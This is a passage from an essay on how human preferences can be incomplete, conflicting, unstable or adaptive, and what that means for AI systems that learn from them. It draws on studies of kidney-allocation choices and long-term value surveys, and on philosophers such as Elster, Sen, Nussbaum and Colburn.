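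Participants may also have liked the random device itself, since someone wary of Urn B may see a coin toss as a way to spread the risk. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, designed another task to test this. As before, about half of the participants made choices that didn't fit models that assume complete preferences and one further condition (that mixing each of two options with the same sure payment doesn't change which one a person prefers). Of this group, about half behaved as though their preferences were incomplete, a third behaved as though they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. So the experiments give clear evidence of incompleteness for roughly a quarter of the participants, rather than half.

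These gaps come from not knowing the odds, but the woman choosing a career may know what each career would be like and still be torn. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2023) provides evidence closer to her case. About 40% of participants expressed incomplete preferences, though they did so infrequently, and this seemed to come more from imprecise tastes than from imprecise beliefs.

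### Three hundred evenings

A person's preferences can conflict even if they are complete and all on one scale. Suppose a writer has 300 free evenings and a novel that will take all of them. The writer lives for the novel, which makes it a categorical desire, while television is just a pleasant way to spend an evening. The finished novel is worth 1,000 to the writer, an unfinished one is worth nothing, and an evening of television is worth 2.

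Each evening, an assistant asks a writer whether working on their novel or watching television would be better that night. One evening of writing yields no value by itself and television yields 2 units, so the writer picks television. After 300 evenings, the writer has 600 units of value and no novel. An assistant trained on these judgements would agree with the writer every time and would be perfectly aligned by any test of its accuracy on single evenings, but it would have defeated the project the writer cares about most.

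| How the writer spends the 300 evenings | Novel | Television | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing every evening | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Television every evening | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Alternating | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Writing on all but one evening | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Several assumptions produce this result:

- The writer judges each evening only by what that evening yields, so progress on the novel earns no credit.
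- The novel is all or nothing. If each chapter were worth something by itself, writing might win on some evenings.
- The writing itself gives less pleasure than television. A writer who enjoyed it at 3 an evening would finish the book without any help.
- There are no spare evenings, so missing one is fatal.
- The values add up, and the novel is worth more than 600. If it were worth 500, the writer would be right to watch television.

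The desire need not be categorical for any of these assumptions to hold. Someone who wanted to convert a loft could fail in the same way. But the failure is worse for the writer, because losing the novel may mean losing a reason to live, and perhaps some of the pleasure of watching television.

The first assumption causes most of the problem, and AI developers often make a similar one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that standard reward functions score each moment and add up the scores. This sum can't easily express preferences that extend over time, such as wanting to keep a promise, unless the description of each moment includes the relevant history. For the writer, the description would have to include how much of the novel is already written. The last evening of writing could then score 1,000, and a system that planned ahead would recommend writing from the start. But a system can't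 learn that score from the writer's evenings of television, because the writer never reached that last evening of writing.

The writer already knows what the finished novel would be worth, so a judge who knew more about its value wouldn't help if the judge considered only what tonight yields. The judge also has to count what writing tonight makes possible, which depends on what the writer will do on the other 299 evenings. Writing tonight is worth 1,000 if the writer is certain to write on all of them, but it's worth nothing if the writer is certain to watch television instead, and then a perfectly informed judge should recommend television.

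Between these extremes, the answer depends heavily on the forecast. If the writer has an independent 98% chance of writing on each later evening, the chance of finishing is 0.98 to the power of 299, or about 0.24%. Writing tonight is then worth about 2.4, slightly more than television. At 97%, it's worth about 0.1. An assistant that accurately predicts this slight unreliability will therefore advise giving up, and its advice will help make the prediction come true.

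Asking the writer to judge longer periods removes the problem, but in general the period has to be as long as the project. Asked to compare whole plans for the 300 evenings, the writer prefers 1,000 to 600. Asked about a week at a time, the writer compares 14 for television with nothing and picks television again. Judging the whole project at once gives the assistant one judgement instead of 300, and the writer has to imagine most of a year in advance. A person may also endorse the plan but reverse the choice when the evening comes.

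Spare evenings make it harder to decide whether to judge each evening separately or all of them together. If a novel takes 300 evenings and the writer has 400, the writer can watch television on the first hundred and still finish. An assistant that says so on each of those evenings is right. If the writer follows the same advice on the next evening, too few evenings remain to finish the book. Real writers seldom know how many evenings they have or how many the book will take.

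### Weights, priority and synthesis

The simplest fix is to give the novel more weight. The weight has to go on each evening's progress, because writing tonight scores zero and multiplying zero has no effect. Dividing the novel's value of 1,000 by the 300 evenings it takes gives each evening of writing a score of about 3.3, which is higher than television's.

But this rewards progress even if the writer never finishes the novel. A writer who gives up after 290 evenings has earned about 967 points for an unfinished novel worth nothing. The assistant could take the points back when the writer gives up, but it would then have to keep track of the whole project, which scoring single evenings was supposed to avoid. Weights also set an exchange rate between the novel and television. If the novel is worth 1,000 points and an evening of television is worth 2, then 501 evenings of television are worth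 more than the novel. Some writers would accept that trade, but if a writer wouldn't give up the novel for any amount of television, no finite weight on the novel is high enough.

Strict priority would suit that writer better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Griffin says that one value trumps another if any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second, however large. If the novel trumps television, the assistant should choose whatever gives the novel the best chance and consider television only to break ties.

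Strict priority requires extreme sacrifices as soon as there is any risk. The writer would have to give up a lifetime of pleasant evenings to avoid a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of finishing the novel. No utility function can represent this attitude. If the novel has a utility of 1,000, such a reduction lowers expected utility by 0.001, and one evening of television outweighs that. Giving the novel a higher number only means that the risk has to be smaller before television outweighs it. Strict priority also can't settle a conflict between two desires that both have it. If the writer also lives for a daughter, the writer needs some other rule to decide whether to spend the evening with her or on the novel.

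A milder version reserves only as much time as the project needs. Griffin calls a related idea "discontinuity", where enough of one value outranks any amount of another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a similar method, which keeps some values within a set range and maximises the rest. With 400 evenings, the assistant could reserve 300 for the novel and leave the writer free to enjoy the other 100. This looks like the best fix for the writer's case, because it needs only a list of protected projects and an estimate of the time each will take. Both the list and the estimates can be wrong, and the writer has to decide which projects to protect.

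The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has a more ambitious proposal, which starts from partial preferences. These are comparisons a person makes in their own mental model of a situation, varying one thing and holding the rest fixed, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor." The writer might have one partial preference for television over work tonight, another for a life with the novel over a life without it, and a third for being someone who finishes things.

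Armstrong's method weights each partial preference by its intensity, extends the preferences to new situations, and combines them into one utility function. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes a procedure that sorts the preferences by level and combines them from the top down, updating the method after each level. The resulting function covers whole histories of the world, so it can count a finished novel as a single achievement. Higher-level preferences can raise or lower the weights of those below, which could reduce the squash player's urge to almost nothing, but a strong desire may still outweigh a weak wish about one's desires. The method therefore avoids giving second-order desires the special authority that Watson questioned, but its result depends heavily on the weights.

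The main difficulty is finding those weights. Behaviour alone can't reveal them, so the method needs a theory of what goes on in people's heads, and designers have to choose what counts as a preference. Armstrong accepts this and says the method constructs a utility function rather than discovering one. That function also ranks all the options, so the woman torn between law and the clarinet would get a definite ranking, partly determined by the designers' choices, even if she still had none.

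She might well reject that ranking. Armstrong expects people to object when a machine tells them what they really prefer, even if they would have been happy with the same conclusion had they reached it themselves. He suggests involving the person in constructing the ranking, but does not settle how the method should treat a preference for rejecting whatever it produces.

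## How much do preferences change, and by what routes?

Any ranking built from a person's preferences, whether by Armstrong's method or by an ordinary reward model, describes those preferences at the time of asking. How long it stays accurate depends on how much the preferences change, and why. People's answers to hard questions vary noticeably within days, while their broad values shift slowly over decades, mostly in early adulthood. Several different processes can produce the same change in a person's answer.

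### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including number of dependants, years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list and any violent crimes. Each session had 60 of these comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The researchers analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions.

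The repeated comparisons give a direct measure of consistency, called response stability. For each person and each comparison,

response stability = (times the person gave their more common answer) / (times they saw the comparison)

(One sentence in the paper defines the opposite fraction, but the formula and the results use this one.) Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who chose by coin toss would average about 62%, because ten tosses usually don't split evenly.

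On average, participants departed from their more common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. At the 20% rate, someone asked ten times would give one answer eight times and the other twice, so two of those answers picked at random would disagree 36% of the time.

People changed their answers much more often when the choice was difficult. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features split evenly. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, and used the weights to score the two patients. The closer the scores, the more often that person's answers changed.

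Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had found much the same in a smaller experiment with up to ten sessions. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time on three contested comparisons, and 1% or less on three easy ones. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (about 14 seconds against 9 in one comparison). The varying answers look like close calls, and some may not be changes of preference, since the woman torn between law and the clarinet would also give varying answers while her state of mind stayed the same.

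Repeated questions show whether answers change, but not whether the person's way of deciding has changed. For that, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is the agreement between the two sets of predictions, corrected for chance:

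model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models agree on 80% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.6. Model stability fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

Low model stability doesn't by itself show that anyone has changed, because 60 answers are too few to determine how a person decides. To estimate the size of this problem, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a chooser who always followed one fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of this chooser's answers agreed only about 89% of the time, compared with about 80% for real people, so more than half of the apparent inconsistency could come from the fitting. But fitting error should be about the same whether two sessions are a day or a week apart, so the fall in agreement over time, though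 small, is better evidence of real change than the low agreement itself.

Participants with unstable preferences were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared participants below the median on both kinds of stability with those above it on both. With a separate model trained on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, though that model did worse for all groups. Some of this gap is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. More worryingly, predictions for the unstable group generally got worse as more time passed since training. This decline was statistically significant in three of four tests and narrowly missed significance in the fourth.

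The study shows that asking once is a poor way to learn someone's preference in a hard case. It can't show how preferences change over a lifetime, because even people who completed all five sessions took only about eight days on average. The participants were also making hypothetical choices about strangers, in a field most of them had probably never thought about. Doctors who make such decisions, or people choosing for themselves, might answer more consistently.

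### Values over decades

Long-term studies have mostly tracked values rather than preferences. Many use a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which includes security, achievement, hedonism and benevolence. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years. They measured rank-order stability, which is the correlation between people's positions relative to one another on a value at two dates. For security, it is 1 if ranking people by how much they cared about it gives the same order in 2008 and 2020, and 0 if the 2008 order does not help predict the 2020 order.

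Across nine values, the average correlation was 0.53 between neighbouring surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Most of the drop from 1 had therefore already happened by the next survey. Real change should build up over time, which suggests that much of the early drop is noise, as in the kidney studies. If nobody's values really changed between neighbouring surveys, noise alone would explain the 0.53, and dividing 0.44 by 0.53 would give a noise-free correlation of about 0.83 over twelve years. That is probably too high, since some people's values must have changed between surveys, but it suggests that values are much more stable than they look from the raw figure of 0.44.

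Rank-order stability misses any change that everyone shares. If everyone in the country came to care more about security by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1. The researchers therefore also compared each person's own ordering of the nine values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation between the two orderings was 0.61, and generational averages ranged from 0.48 among Millennials, the youngest generation, to 0.64 among Baby-boomers. A quarter of people scored below 0.47, and at least one had almost reversed their ordering.

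*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found continued but slower change among German adults in two even longer surveys. One followed highly educated peace activists from their late twenties to their mid-forties. On a nine-point scale, the average importance they gave to openness to change (pleasure, daring and creativity) fell from 4.76 to 4.58 over ten years, then returned to 4.76. Surveying them only at the beginning and end would have shown no change in this average.

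The other survey covered 7,833 people from the general population over 26 years, though only 22% gave answers spanning the whole period. Between their early twenties and mid-forties, people came to care less about openness and more about having a happy partnership and children, which the researchers classed as conservation. The rise in conservation may therefore have more to do with reaching the age for starting a family than with becoming conservative in the usual sense.

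In both surveys, about half of the variation in people's answers came from the same person answering differently at different times. But individual trends over time explained only 3 to 10% of the variation, so most of the differences in a person's answers did not reflect a steady shift from one set of values to another. Some were probably due to measurement error.

### Can people foresee the change?

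A person who gives an assistant instructions for the next ten years is in effect predicting that they will still want the same things. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argues that people of all ages make this prediction too readily. In one of its studies, 7,130 adults named their favourite music, food, type of holiday and hobby, and their best friend. Some said whether each had been the same ten years earlier, and others predicted whether each would be the same ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, which cover the same decade of life. People predicted fewer changes than those ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller among older people but remained after 50.

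They also found that the illusion could cost people money. Some participants said what they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said what they would pay to see a concert in the coming week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago. The first group offered more, although in both cases the concert would take place ten years after the band was a favourite.

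Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the finding would be easier to believe with data on actual change, because people may misremember what they were like. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial answer for personality. In a separate sample tested twice about nine years apart, the agreement between the two tests was 0.52. The memories of their own participants implied an agreement of 0.51, and the participants' predictions implied 0.65. So participants remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. The researchers had no such check for tastes, and relied on the reasonable argument that people can remember who their best friend was.

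Another weakness of the question about tastes is that even a well-informed person could seem to underestimate change. Suppose each of someone's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing in ten years. The best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so someone who knew these odds would predict no changes, even though two should be expected on average. The researchers addressed a related worry by asking another group simply how much they would "change as a person", and found the same gap, but they didn't ask a question like that about tastes.

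Later research followed the same people over time and compared their predictions with what happened, but it measured life satisfaction rather than preferences. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, report that 36% of 2,390 American adults expected too little change over about a decade, 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. They conclude that the illusion doesn't describe most people. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson had analysed data from the same survey and concluded that it supports their claim. Both sides are right about the numbers, because people expected slightly too little change on average (they predicted 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and moved by 0.97), even though most individuals did not.

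Expecting little further change may also be sensible at some ages. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but would not become more so over the next ten. That roughly matches how these traits develop in most people. Yet people also seem to underestimate change in others. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), 887 Americans rated how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and they rated the main personality traits as changing less than almost all the others. But in surveys that followed 166,971 people over time, those traits changed about as much as characteristics such as income and self-esteem, and often more.

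People probably expect too little change in themselves, but the underestimate looks modest where researchers have compared predictions with outcomes. Nobody seems to have made that comparison for preferences.

### Do life projects outlast tastes?

If Williams is right that ground projects help make up a person's character, they should last longer than a liking for a band. There seems to be no direct test of this. A good one would follow the same people for years and compare how quickly their reasons for living and their everyday tastes changed.

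The closest evidence comes from *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals* (Atherton, Grijalva and colleagues, 2020), which followed students from their first week at the University of California, Berkeley, until they were about 40. The students repeatedly rated how important various goals were to them. The table gives the rank-order stability of each group of goals.

| Goals | Age 18 to 22 | Age 22 to 40 | Age 18 to 40 |
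| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family and relationships | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Religious | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Aesthetic (being creative) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Political | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Social (helping others) | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Economic (career and wealth) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Hedonistic (having fun) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Between ages 22 and 40, family goals were the most stable and having fun was the least stable, as Williams's account would suggest. But between 18 and 40, career and wealth goals were the least stable, which fits his account less well because many people live for their work. The sample was also small, since only 251 of the original 508 students remained at 40.

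More importantly, these ratings don't measure projects or tastes, which can change while the goals behind them stay the same. Someone who swaps nightclubs for gardening may value fun as much as ever, although their tastes have changed. Someone who divorces and remarries may give family the top rating throughout, although they are now devoted to different people.

The average importance people gave to each of the seven groups of goals fell from age 18 to age 40. Atherton and colleagues suggest that by middle age people have achieved some of their goals and run out of time for others. A lower rating for wanting to marry may therefore mean only that the person is now married.

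### Six routes to a different answer

Suppose Alice makes her request about unhealthy food in January and cancels it in June. This could have happened in at least six ways.

| Route | What happens | Alice in June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | The answer varies for no lasting reason | She is distracted, and on most evenings she would have chosen soup |
| Learning | New information, or practice at choosing, changes what the person prefers | Her doctor has told her that she is fine |
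| Predictable reversal | The ranking depends, in a fixed way, on how soon each option is available | It is late, and the food could be there in twenty minutes |
| Drift | Preferences change gradually, without the person deciding to change them | She has slowly come to care less about her health |
| Deliberate change | The person sets out to change what they want | She has worked at being less anxious about food |
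| Transformation | An experience changes what the person values, in a way they couldn't fully imagine beforehand | She has survived a serious accident and no longer wants to ration her pleasures |

The assistant's record of her orders could look the same in all six cases, but asking her again can help distinguish them. If the change was noise, she will probably go back to her usual answer, and further changes will show no lasting trend. If she learned something, her new answer should last as long as she believes what she learned. Her deeper aim may not have changed in that case. She may want to be healthy as much as ever but now think that an occasional burger does no harm.

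People can also learn without new facts, by working out what matters to them as they make choices. In the kidney study, the most consistent participants relied more and more on a single feature as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been forming a clearer view, or may have been getting tired and taking a short cut. An AI system should follow their later answers if their views were becoming clearer, but their earlier ones if they were tiring. Choices alone don't show which happened, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

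But the reasons people give may not match their choices either. When participants rated how much each feature had influenced them, the most consistent participants' ratings matched their choices least. They relied on only a few features but said that more had mattered.

### A reversal without a change of rule

A predictable reversal needs more explanation, because the person's preferences seem to change while the way they value things stays the same. Suppose someone values a future reward by this rule:

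value = amount / (1 + days of delay)

In this simple form of hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and then more slowly. The person can have either 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 15.

| Day of asking | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 15 | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50/11 = 4.55 | 100/16 = 6.25 | 100 |
| 6 | 50/5 = 10 | 100/10 = 10 | Equal |
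| 9 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/7 = 14.3 | 50 |
| 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/6 = 16.7 | 50 |

On day 0 the person prefers to wait for the larger reward. On day 6 they value the two rewards equally, and after that they prefer the smaller, earlier one. Their preference changes only because both rewards are getting closer, which raises the value of the earlier one faster. They have learned nothing new and have applied the same rule every day.

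The reversal comes from the shape of the discount curve, not from impatience itself. Under exponential discounting, each day of delay cuts a reward's value by the same percentage. At 10% a day, the larger reward is always worth about 1.18 times the smaller one, because the five extra days reduce its value by the same proportion no matter when the person compares the two rewards. At 15% a day, the person is more impatient and prefers the smaller reward, but prefers it from day 0 and never switches. The hyperbolic rule used here is unrealistically steep, since it halves the value of anything a day away, but gentler versions produce the same kind of reversal with other amounts and dates.

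Asking about the distant future can help distinguish this from drift. On day 10, when the person wants the 50 now, a researcher could ask them to choose between 50 on day 110 and 100 on day 115. By the same rule, these are worth about 0.50 and 0.94, so the person again prefers to wait. Someone who had become generally more impatient might take the smaller reward in this choice too. Likewise, if Alice orders fast food tonight but still wants her assistant to refuse next month's orders, her view of her health has probably not changed.

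A reward model that included the delays could fit both of the person's choices with one fixed formula. Without the delays, the two choices would look contradictory, and the model could end up scoring the rewards as equal. Some apparent changes of preference therefore come from incomplete descriptions of the options.

### Slow changes and sudden ones

Drift best fits most of the long-term evidence on values. Leijen and colleagues list three sources that Schwartz proposed for changes in adults' values: society-wide events such as a war or an economic crisis, the physical decline of old age, and personal events such as leaving school or retiring. People can also adjust what they want to what they can get, forming what are called adaptive preferences. Drift in values can then spread to more specific views. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) found that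 people's values seemed to influence their attitudes, for example to marriage and income equality, more than the other way round. Values and attitudes both changed gradually, and the effects were small.

Deliberate change starts when a person acts on a second-order desire, for instance by avoiding certain company or keeping up a routine until it becomes enjoyable. Such desires are common. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* notes that young adults have the strongest goals to change their own personality, but that many middle-aged and older people have them too. Wanting to change does not guarantee success, but Wright and colleagues describe as promising the early evidence that targeted programmes can change personality traits. If Alice has spent months learning to worry less about food, her order in June reflects a change she planned, and an assistant that held her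 to her January request would be undoing her work.

In a transformation, a person can't fully judge their new preferences in advance, because understanding them depends partly on having the experience. Becoming a parent is the usual example. Surveys taken years apart can't easily separate transformation from drift, since both appear as a difference between two answers. Frequent surveys around the event would help, because a transformation should show up as a sudden shift that lasts.

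The routes often combine. A couple may decide to have a child partly because they hope it will change them, then change in ways they hadn't imagined, and over the next ten years slowly lose interest in most of what they used to do at weekends. Even a complete record of their choices would not show how much of the change they had intended. Outside influences, including AI systems, can also start or speed up a change by any of these routes.

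## When does an adapted or transformed preference still carry authority?

Knowing how a preference changed is sometimes enough to know whether to follow it. If Alice orders a burger because her doctor has told her she is fine, her assistant should place the order, since she knows more than she did in January. Adapted and transformed preferences are harder to judge. People who adapt come to want what they can get, so their contentment may reflect only how few options they had. People transformed by an experience judge it by the values it gave them. Both groups sincerely approve of how things turned out, but the change produced that approval.

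### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, uses the story against utilitarians who measure welfare by how far people get what they want. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

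Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. Wanting things that are out of reach is uncomfortable, and a drive to escape the discomfort changes what the person wants without their noticing. People can also deliberately fit their wants to their options. They notice that they are frustrated, work out why, and try to want something else, as Stoic and Buddhist writers recommend. Elster calls this character planning and has no general objection to it, because the person is acting on a second-order desire.

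Planners also usually learn to value what they have, while people who adapt devalue what they can't have. In Elster's example, a man in a less than perfect marriage can learn to appreciate his wife's good points, or dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down. Adaptation also tends to go too far, leaving people wanting less than they could get. But these are only tendencies, and Elster thinks that in general one has to look at how the preference formed.

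Learning can also look like adaptation. Suppose a farm labourer moves to the city reluctantly and comes to prefer it. If he has only got used to the city, moving him back to the farm will restore his old preference, but if he has discovered what city life offers, the move alone won't. Elster admits that this test is rough, since addiction also produces preferences that last.

A person may also restrict their own options in advance, as Alice did when she asked her assistant to refuse her orders. Her preference came before the restriction, so the match between them is no reason for suspicion. Elster warns that the restriction can later start to shape the preference. After two years of refusals, Alice may say that she never much liked burgers anyway, and it will be hard to tell whether she still holds her original view or has adapted to the rule.

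Elster tentatively suggests a condition that concerns only the pattern of someone's preferences. Let P₁ mean "strictly prefers" while one set of options is available, and let P₂ mean the same once the set has changed. Autonomy requires that there be no two options x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

Losing an option may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it shouldn't reverse a strict preference. If the fox used to like raspberries more than strawberries, losing the grapes gives him no reason to prefer strawberries. In one of Elster's examples, a free civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once in the camp, with freedom no longer an option, the same person ranks being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. Someone with real Stoic self-command would have become indifferent between being a prisoner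 and being free, but would still have ranked being a guard below both.

As it stands, the condition is too broad. A driver who loses their car may discover that they like cycling better. Their preference reversed because their options changed, but they learned something, and nobody would want to discount their new preference.

### Contentment in a deprived life

In *The Standard of Living*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1985) describes someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with their lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen cannot believe that this person is doing well just because they are happy. He accepts that happiness is valuable but denies that it is all that matters.

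Sen also separates happiness and desire from valuing. People can sensibly say that they still value something but have learnt to be happy without it. It also makes sense to say "I desire it because I value it", while "I value it because I desire it" is usually strange. So someone who is content without something, or doesn't actively wish for it, may still value it.

Some of Sen's examples are not adaptation in Elster's sense. Propaganda is something other people do to a person, which Elster classes as manipulation. But he doubts that rulers can produce resignation at will. Resignation benefits the rulers, but he thinks it arises because the ruled would find constant frustration unbearable.

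In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. One of her examples is Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India. Her employers paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children, and she also did all the housework. She didn't protest or think any of this was wrong, because she saw it as just the way things were.

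Jayamma's preferences may not have changed at all. If someone had offered her equal pay, she might have taken it at once. In that case she had stopped yearning for better pay but still preferred it, and an observer who took her silence to mean that she preferred her current pay would be making a factual mistake. A real offer is therefore one of the most useful ways to check what someone prefers. Elster similarly argues that if people want something and know they are free not to have it, their want can't be the result of having no alternative. An offer is much less informative if accepting it is dangerous, or if the person doesn't know what the alternative would be like.

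Elster's longest example is the Industrial Revolution, which may have raised people's hopes faster than their incomes. The table illustrates his argument with invented numbers for total satisfaction.

| | Village life | Early industry | Richer industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the wants people have in the village | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| By the wants people have after industrialisation | 3 | 6 | 9 |

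Before industrialisation, the villagers like village life best. Afterwards, the same people wouldn't go back, but they are less satisfied (6, down from 10) because they can now picture a life they don't have. A utilitarian who uses only rankings can't recommend either life, since each set of wants favours a different one. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to recommend the village. Elster rejects that advice because he doesn't believe the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. If it did, he says, tranquillisers would be a good way to solve social problems. Alice's soothing assistant did something similar when it left her satisfied but eating badly.

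Elster concedes that some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic hopes rather than more ambitious wants. This leaves a gap in the argument, because a utilitarian could reasonably ignore frustration that rests on a false belief. Since hopes and wants influence each other, he sees no simple way to separate them.

### History, content and endorsement

Philosophers have proposed several tests for when to discount a preference like the fox's, based on how it came about, what it is a preference for, or what the person would think of it on reflection.

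In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) defends a test based on how a preference was formed. Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptation is bad and that character planning, or deliberately shaping one's own desires, isn't, but thinks Elster never explains the difference. Calling adaptation "causal" doesn't help, because planning has causes too. Condemning every preference formed unconsciously would rule out too much, since people rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy. Colburn's answer is that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that what explains the preference could no longer explain it if the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and the audience wants ice cream at the interval. Anyone who learned of the trick would either find another reason for wanting ice cream or come to see the desire as an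 unwelcome craving. Similarly, Aesop's fox can't think the grapes are sour while knowing that he thinks so only because they are too high.

A covert history doesn't always seem to matter, however. Imagine a man who couldn't afford to live by the sea and, without realising it, talked himself into loving the hills. Thirty years later he knows every bird on them, and learning how his preference began wouldn't change it. Colburn could reply that the birds now explain the preference, so nothing covert remains. That seems right, but it means the test concerns what sustains a preference today, and a covert origin doesn't count against it. Passing the test also doesn't establish that a preference is independent, because Colburn presents freedom from covert influence as necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is enough. Jayamma's preference might pass, for example, since she may have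 known why she had stopped hoping.

Under a content test, a preference loses authority if it is for something that leaves the person badly off, however the preference was formed. This captures what seems wrong in Sen's and Nussbaum's cases. But the test would also reject the preference of a fasting monk, who eats as little as a starving man but whose preference deserves respect. The test can also pass a preference that deserves suspicion. The AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann describes Elsa, who joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love the music. There is nothing wrong with loving jazz, so Elsa's preference passes the test despite how she acquired it.

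Under the endorsement test, a preference counts if the person would still stand by it after learning where it came from. This gives the right answer for the man in the hills, and for the monk if he knows why he fasts. The test has trouble with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, which Colburn discusses. A woman has been brought up to desire obedience to her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wants not to have such disobedient desires. If she learns that her upbringing made her this way, she may be grateful for it. Yet her reluctance to wash the dishes seems more like her own view than her approval of obedience does. This raises Watson's question again about what gives second-order desires their authority, since an upbringing can shape the endorsing attitude as easily as the one it endorses.

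Endorsement still looks like the best default of the three, because it fails mainly when something has damaged the person's ability to judge, whereas the other two can go wrong even when that ability is intact. But to apply it, we need some way to tell when that damage has occurred.

### Who decides that a preference is adaptive?

This can seem to allow outsiders to overrule people who say they are content. The charge of paternalism is especially serious when well-off professionals judge the preferences of poor women, and even more so if nobody can say exactly what makes a preference adaptive. The philosopher Serene Khader complains that Nussbaum relies on vivid examples instead of a clear account of adaptive preferences.

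Khader defines a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that made flourishing difficult, and if we would expect them to give it up in better conditions. The last condition is a prediction, so it can turn out to be false. Khader also denies that such preferences show a general lack of autonomy. For example, a woman may accept less food than her husband and still bargain shrewdly for her daughter's schooling. Suspecting that a preference is adaptive is therefore a reason to talk to the person about it and involve them in deciding what should change, but it doesn't entitle anyone to decide for them.

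Nussbaum instead argues that policy should aim to give people central capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do and be certain things, and let people choose whether to use them. The monk's fasting is not a problem for this view, because he could eat if he wanted to.

Both replies work better when helping someone means adding an option than when it means taking one away. Paying Jayamma as much as the men doesn't override anything she wants, even if she never asked for equal pay. But if Alice's assistant decided that her taste for burgers was adaptive (perhaps she grew up where there was little else) and refused to order one, it would be overriding her, even if it had a good theory of how she came to like them.

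### Good for her now, bad for her then

Suppose a woman of eighteen wants to study medicine, but her family won't allow it. She marries young, and raising children changes her so deeply that at forty she prefers her life at home to any career. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference, such as hers, can be prudentially good (good for the person who holds it) from one point in time and bad from another.

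Applied to this woman, the argument runs as follows.

1. Raising children has changed what she cares about.
2. Given what she now cares about, life at home may be better for her than a medical career would now be.
3. At eighteen, she had not yet changed, and medical school would have changed her too.
4. The woman of eighteen might have been better off going through that change instead.

So her preference can be good for her at forty, although forming it was a bad prospect for her at eighteen. This is easiest to believe if well-being consists in pleasure or getting what one wants, since she now enjoys and wants her family life. It's harder to believe if some things are good for people whether or not they want them, but Terlazzo argues that it holds on all the most widely defended theories of well-being.

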